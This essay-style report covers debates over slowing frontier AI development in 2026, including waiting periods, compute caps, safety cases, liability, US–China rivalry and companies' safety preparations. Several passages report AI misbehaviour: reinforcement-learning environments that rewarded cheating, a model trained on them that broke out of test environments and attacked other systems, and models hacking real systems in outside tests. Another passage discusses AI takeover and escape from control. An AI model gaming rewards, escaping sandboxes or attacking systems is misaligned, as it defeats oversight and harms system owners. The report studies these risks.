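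Officials would still need to decide what was unacceptable, without a numerical limit like the one in aviation. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He supports the power anyway, because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public's interest.

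Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Someone would have to judge the danger to set the limit, but regulators could then enforce it without estimating each model's risk. The limit would also slow harmless research, and a company that used its computing power more efficiently could still make dangerous progress.

### How much time a 60 to 90 day wait would buy

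Amodei's speed limit works similarly. After a company trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve later ones. A regulator could extend the period substantially. Neither the company nor the regulator would have to prove whether the model was safe, but they could still disagree about what counts as "significantly greater".

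The AI Futures Project estimated that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges, and the project assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover even small improvements to a model.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model of AI progress to study a later milestone, superintelligence. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because research continues during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

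In September, Amodei had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days for each day waited, and a 60-day wait by about 2.1 days. At the lower rate, gaining one year would take a wait of nearly six months, and probably more, because longer waits seem to gain less per day.

How much a four-month wait reduces risk depends on the speed of safety work. If safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each month, a 10% chance of catastrophe would fall to 8.1% in 126 days and to 5.4% in a year. If it removes 30% a month, the chance would fall to 2.3% in 126 days. A regulator would need evidence on this rate to choose a sensible length for the wait.

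### Regulatory capture and liability

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser who used to lead the administration's AI policy, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests, for example by making them too expensive for new competitors. The charge deserves attention because Anthropic would have an advantage in a system built around practices it already follows. Embedded evaluators, licensed tests and frequent risk assessments cost a large company relatively little, but a newcomer approaching the frontier might struggle to pay for them.

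But several parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-interest. Small companies far from the frontier would be exempt. The speed limit would hurt the leader most, since a competitor still catching up might not have a model strong enough to trigger it. Amodei also opposes two protections that large companies often seek. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that obeying the new law shouldn't shield a company from liability, and that states should remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Anthropic's motives may be mixed, but that doesn't settle whether the rules would reduce the risk.

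Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies, instead of a system of government approval. Courts would judge harm after it happened, so companies and their insurers would have to estimate the risk in advance, rather than the government, because they would pay if they were wrong. The European Union will have both liability and a regulator, since its stricter product liability rules, which cover software, apply from 9 December 2026.

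No company could pay for a global catastrophe, so liability alone isn't enough, and Amodei wants regulation as well. Sacks thinks the danger is exaggerated. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Someone who expects only ordinary accidents can reasonably rely on the courts, so the two men disagree about policy largely because they disagree about how great the danger is.

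### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other American nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

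The nonprofits have a difficult case. California courts can order a company to stop an unfair practice, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have generally had to show that they lost money or property because of it. A catastrophe that hasn't happened yet hasn't caused such a loss. A judge would also have to decide how much risk is unfair without a legal limit to apply.

The evidence is well chosen, because executives can hardly dismiss their own forecasts as ignorant. But if lawyers can use a 25% forecast or a rating of "low" against the company that published it, other companies have a reason to publish nothing. Laws that require risk assessments and penalise misleading ones would reduce that incentive.

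### Growth and rivalry with China

Economic growth is the Trump administration's main reason for avoiding stricter rules. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House proposed a national framework earlier in 2026 that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory body. If Congress overrode the laws in California, New York and Illinois without replacing them, the voluntary accord would be the main federal check on catastrophic accidents.

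Other governments share some of this enthusiasm. In September 2026, all G20 members, including China, endorsed an American text that recommends light regulation by existing agencies. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), from the same meeting, presents AI as a source of productivity and industrial growth. Neither text calculates how much risk that growth would justify. In Jones's model, the acceptable risk depends heavily on whether AI brings only wealth or also longer lives, so a government that cites growth as its reason for moving quickly ought to explain which benefits it means.

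Competition with China limits how long the United States can wait. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks leading American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A four-month delay from a 60-day wait would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead. If the lead is only three months, as Raschka's comparison of public models suggests, the delay would use up all of it. These estimates assume that Chinese developers continue at full speed, but Amodei wants tighter chip export controls to slow them down.

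Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any lead the United States could have, so the country needs an agreement with China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and was determined to race, he would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

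The American government has moved only a little in that direction. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, its delegation presented "the rejection of global governance" as part of its policy, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident after it starts, but it doesn't commit either country to accepting less risk.

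Domestic politics may change sooner. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Congress was in no hurry in September to act on the industry's calls for regulation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, expected the balance of power in Washington to shift after the November elections and noted growing demands for restrictions on AI development.

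## Should preparation and slowing down wait until the estimates are high?

Preparation shouldn't wait, because safeguards, security and international agreements take months or years to build, while a risk estimate can change within weeks. Anthropic, for example, raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" between June and August 2026. Slowing down is harder to decide on because it delays the benefits of AI, and its supporters disagree about what should trigger it.

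### Why clear evidence can come too late

Suppose that new safeguards take 12 months to build. Until they are ready, the company keeps developing and using its models, and the monthly risk of a catastrophe doubles every two months. With these invented figures, the result depends heavily on when the work starts:

| Monthly risk when work on safeguards starts | Monthly risk in the twelfth month | Total risk over the 12 months |
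|---|---|---|
| 1 in 64,000 | 0.07% | 0.24% |
| 1 in 8,000 | 0.57% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 14% |

Each row starts six months later than the one above it. With present methods, people can't reliably distinguish a risk of 1 in 64,000 from one of 1 in 8,000, so a company that waits for clear evidence could easily start as late as the last row.

The company could instead wait until the risk reached 1 in 1,000, then stop training and using its strongest models while it built the safeguards. That pause would last a year, which is longer than any developer's lead. If the company had done nine months of the work beforehand, it would need to pause for only three months.

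Early preparation may be unnecessary. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the risk grows in this way, and otherwise there is no danger. Starting a year earlier still lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1.4 percentage points if the company doesn't pause. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, that reduction is worth about $140 billion, even though there is a 90% chance that the work would prevent nothing.

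Anthropic faced a smaller version of this problem in 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company concluded in early April that its exposure to attacks was growing faster than its defences. It reassigned about 150 product engineers and took researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

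That April, Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules it uses to train models, for about a month. Staff had been producing new environments faster than the company could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as ways to earn a high score by cheating.

To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The company's public models did nothing as severe. The experiment supports Anthropic's suspicion that the spring work prevented worse accidents, though it can't show how much the work reduced the risk.

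Anthropic's models hacked real systems in tests run by an outside organisation, and the company admits that it had overlooked such tests in its spring preparations. Preparation that starts in time can still miss the place where an accident happens, which is a reason to begin early enough for trial runs.

### What companies and governments are preparing

Anthropic publishes dates for some of its preparations in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In October 2026, Anthropic listed these goals:

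| Goal | Target date |
|---|---|
| Publish a proposal on outside evaluators working inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats | 1 January 2027 |
| Investigate suspected cyberattacks by users almost entirely automatically | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish policy options for controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 |
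| Greatly strengthen internal systems against theft and tampering | 1 July 2027 |

The last date, the deadline for the main security goal, looks late. In the same document, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have finished most of its goals by then, but doesn't list the main security goal among them. In November, almost eight months before the security deadline, it announced that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research.

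Some safeguards may take even longer. In May, Anthropic doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had put off the matching physical security.

The October list contains no dated goal for alignment. Anthropic had retired its earlier one, partly because an extra check of its training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Six weeks later it announced a large transfer of staff. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment and related work. The transfer therefore moves people out of building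 and running new models as well as adding them to safety.

OpenAI has said it is moving 5–10% of its computing power from training toward safety. By August, its head of safety systems, a former leader of its safety teams and its head of ethics had left, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Google, along with the other signatories of the White House accord, has promised to form an internal safety team by 31 December.

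Public funding for alignment research is small by comparison. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers, had about £27 million in February 2026, some of it from companies and charities. Ortutay reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market listing in November, more than 2,000 times as much. The company won't spend all of that on making models more capable, but the gap is still very large. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is usually justified, and 1% would be around $300 billion a year in the United States alone.

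Governments have made less visible progress on plans for an emergency in which people lose control of an AI system. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the federal cybersecurity agency to adapt its incident-response playbooks to AI, and the government has since taken steps toward a hotline with China. A full plan would also need to specify who can order a data centre to shut down, how quickly, and how to check that no copy of the model is still running elsewhere.

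### The letter asking for brakes

*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed on 28 July 2026, called for governments to prepare for a slowdown before one was needed. It said that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the industry, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The number of signatories rose to 1,324. The software developer Simon Willison lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

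In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz stresses that the letter's signatories didn't ask for development to slow down immediately. That made the letter easier to sign for people who disagree about the present risk, because someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can still want the ability to slow development.

An agreement would also help with the competitive problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly acknowledge this problem. Anthropic wrote in August that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a "lawful, verifiable, effective" way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible. Lawfulness matters because competitors who agree to slow down together could break antitrust law.

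In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to agree on a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for the federal government. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

The lack of tools only partly justifies waiting. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government could require American AI companies to slow down today with little setup. For example, it could order them to use all their computing power to serve customers. Preparation would make a slowdown less disruptive and more effective, mainly because regulators could then allow some kinds of research to continue.

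### Safety cases or limits on computing power

Many supporters of pacing want safety cases to determine when a company must stop. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company would have to convince outside auditors that its model won't cause harm or escape human control, and would have to halt development if it failed. Amodei similarly proposes blocking models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities.

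The AI Futures Project thinks safety cases are the wrong trigger for slowing down for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies and investors pressed them to approve models. Westover thinks companies would likely carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval".

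Westover also thinks the trigger would come too late. A driver heading for a cliff shouldn't plan to brake just before the edge, even if they know exactly where it is, because the brakes may work less well than expected. Stopping AI development may also be harder than expected. If security is poor, someone could steal the methods for building a dangerous model before its developer has deployed or even built it. International negotiations take time, and a rival government has little reason to believe a promise to stop later.

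Such a rule could reduce what people know about the danger. If a company has to halt after its model attacks something in a hacking test, it has a reason to run fewer of those tests.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how the AI Futures Project's alternative, a cap on computing power for capabilities research, would work. Each company would log every job on its computers, classify it by whether it helps to make AI more capable, and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check them. The company would then have to move computing power to other uses, as in this invented example:

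| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research that doesn't increase capabilities, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining 1–2% serves customers and also produces training data. Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", runaway progress in which AI improves AI, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use that time to negotiate something more lasting.

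A cap on the share of computing power also loosens as companies buy more chips. If a company cut capabilities research from 64% to 15% of its computing power, but its total computing power doubled every year, that research would have as much as before in a little over two years. Westover mentions a tighter version, fixed at 10% of what companies spend at the end of 2026. Another of his options would bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, a much longer wait than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes.

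Caps require difficult judgements too. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that they have no precise definition of capabilities research. Work on safety often makes models more useful, so a company could label a project "safety" when its main result was a stronger model. Lifland and colleagues suggest making companies publish, with few exceptions, all the code and results from computing power they count as safety work. This would discourage mislabelling, because few companies would want to give valuable methods to a competitor.

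### The case for judging the risk itself

Some of the best arguments for safety cases come from the AI Futures Project's own earlier work. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their best guess at the ideal rule was a maximum level of risk enforced by outside assessors, although it would need more preparation and be hard to run well. If one way of building AI were much safer but needed ten times as much computing power, a compute cap would give companies a strong reason to avoid it, while a risk limit would give them a reason to use it.

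A cap also treats careful and reckless companies alike. A reckless company can still cause an accident using only 15% of its computers, and a careful one would have to wait even with strong evidence of safety. Under a risk limit, the careful company could go ahead and use its better models for safety research.

A strict auditor would keep blocking dangerous models until someone could make a convincing safety case for them, whereas a one-year delay would end on schedule whether or not researchers had solved the problem. Axios reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, likewise thinks pacing should mean giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay.

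Some of Westover's objections apply only to a narrow version of the idea. A broader law could cover training, internal use and security, as Amodei's would, and set the trigger well below the level at which danger is expected.

The pressure on auditors is harder to remove. An auditor with the power to block models could face the situation METR faced over automated research, where it believed a model was safe but the developer had argued the case badly. The auditor would then have to decide whether to block the model. Auditors who approve models in that situation will find it harder to refuse later, when the evidence is weak and the model is actually dangerous.

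The level at which a risk limit is set also matters. Lifland and colleagues give less than 1% existential risk per month as an example of a limit. A company that stayed just under it for a year could create a total risk of about 11%, more than a thousand times Britain's yearly limit for a member of the public.

For now, a cap on computing power is the better way to begin a slowdown, since regulators can check computing power more easily than they can judge whether a new kind of AI is trustworthy. A good safety case would be a better reason to lift the cap than the end of a fixed period. Westover fears that auditors will approve too much, and that safety cases could delay companies so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first. Using safety cases to lift a cap would reduce the danger from lax auditors, but it could increase the danger that an adversary gets ahead.

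### When restraint helps and when it backfires

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, supports building the ability to slow AI development, even though he sees many ways to misuse it. He first argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safety research takes time. If developers need two years to learn how to control the next generation of AI but build it in one, they won't learn in time, however good their research is. AI systems that do safety research could shorten the two years, but they too would need enough time.

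Carlsmith thinks that anyone who accepts that there are realistic cases in which humanity has to slow down to survive, but still rules out slowing down, is in effect saying "our plan is to die" in those cases. Opponents of restraint can deny that any such case is realistic, but he thinks they often avoid the point.

Restraint helps most when people can enforce it and use the time it gives them. Training and running frontier models takes large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which governments could control. Improvements in algorithms are much harder to detect or prevent. As algorithms improve, a hidden data centre that was once too small to build a dangerous model could become large enough.

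An agreement also needs a way to let development resume. Carlsmith calls halting progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps "green-lighting". A halt is simpler, because inspectors only have to confirm that everyone has stopped. To approve a new model, inspectors from several countries might have to see its algorithms and other secrets, and countries that distrust each other would be reluctant to share them.

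Restraint can also make the world more dangerous. Carlsmith worries most that international controls would concentrate power over AI in a few hands, or that democracies would fall behind authoritarian states. A badly designed slowdown could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer, and that backlash might prevent a later slowdown that is more necessary.

Another danger is an overhang, a store of unused progress that someone could release all at once. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines the AI Futures Project's proposal for an American–Chinese deal that would pause improvements in AI software from about 2030 while the number of chips kept growing. Computing power would be about 100 times greater by 2033 and 10,000 times greater by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An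 explosion that would have taken a year without the extra computing power would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (5 × 5, or 25 times faster), and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

A limit on research computing has a milder form of the same weakness, because a company could switch its customer-serving chips back to research when the limit ended. Regulators could reduce this risk by raising the limit in small steps. The blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* by felipecalerof makes a related case for flexible limits over a complete pause, arguing that flexible limits give people more time at the levels of AI ability where they need it most.

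Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, supports pacing but considers most methods almost unworkable today (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026). Limits on computing power are popular because they are easy to measure, but he thinks companies could game them fairly easily. Safety standards and limits on the speed of progress have practical problems too, so he would use all three in sequence. He adds that regular reports may not keep up with the technology, since a great deal could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

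Leicht nevertheless expects American politicians to try to slow AI soon, as accidents continue and the speed of progress begins to frighten them. He thinks they will use a crude method, such as shutting down a company or banning new models, if nobody has prepared a good way to slow down. The government has already intervened abruptly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Export controls restrict who can use a model, so they do little to prevent an accident inside the company that built it.
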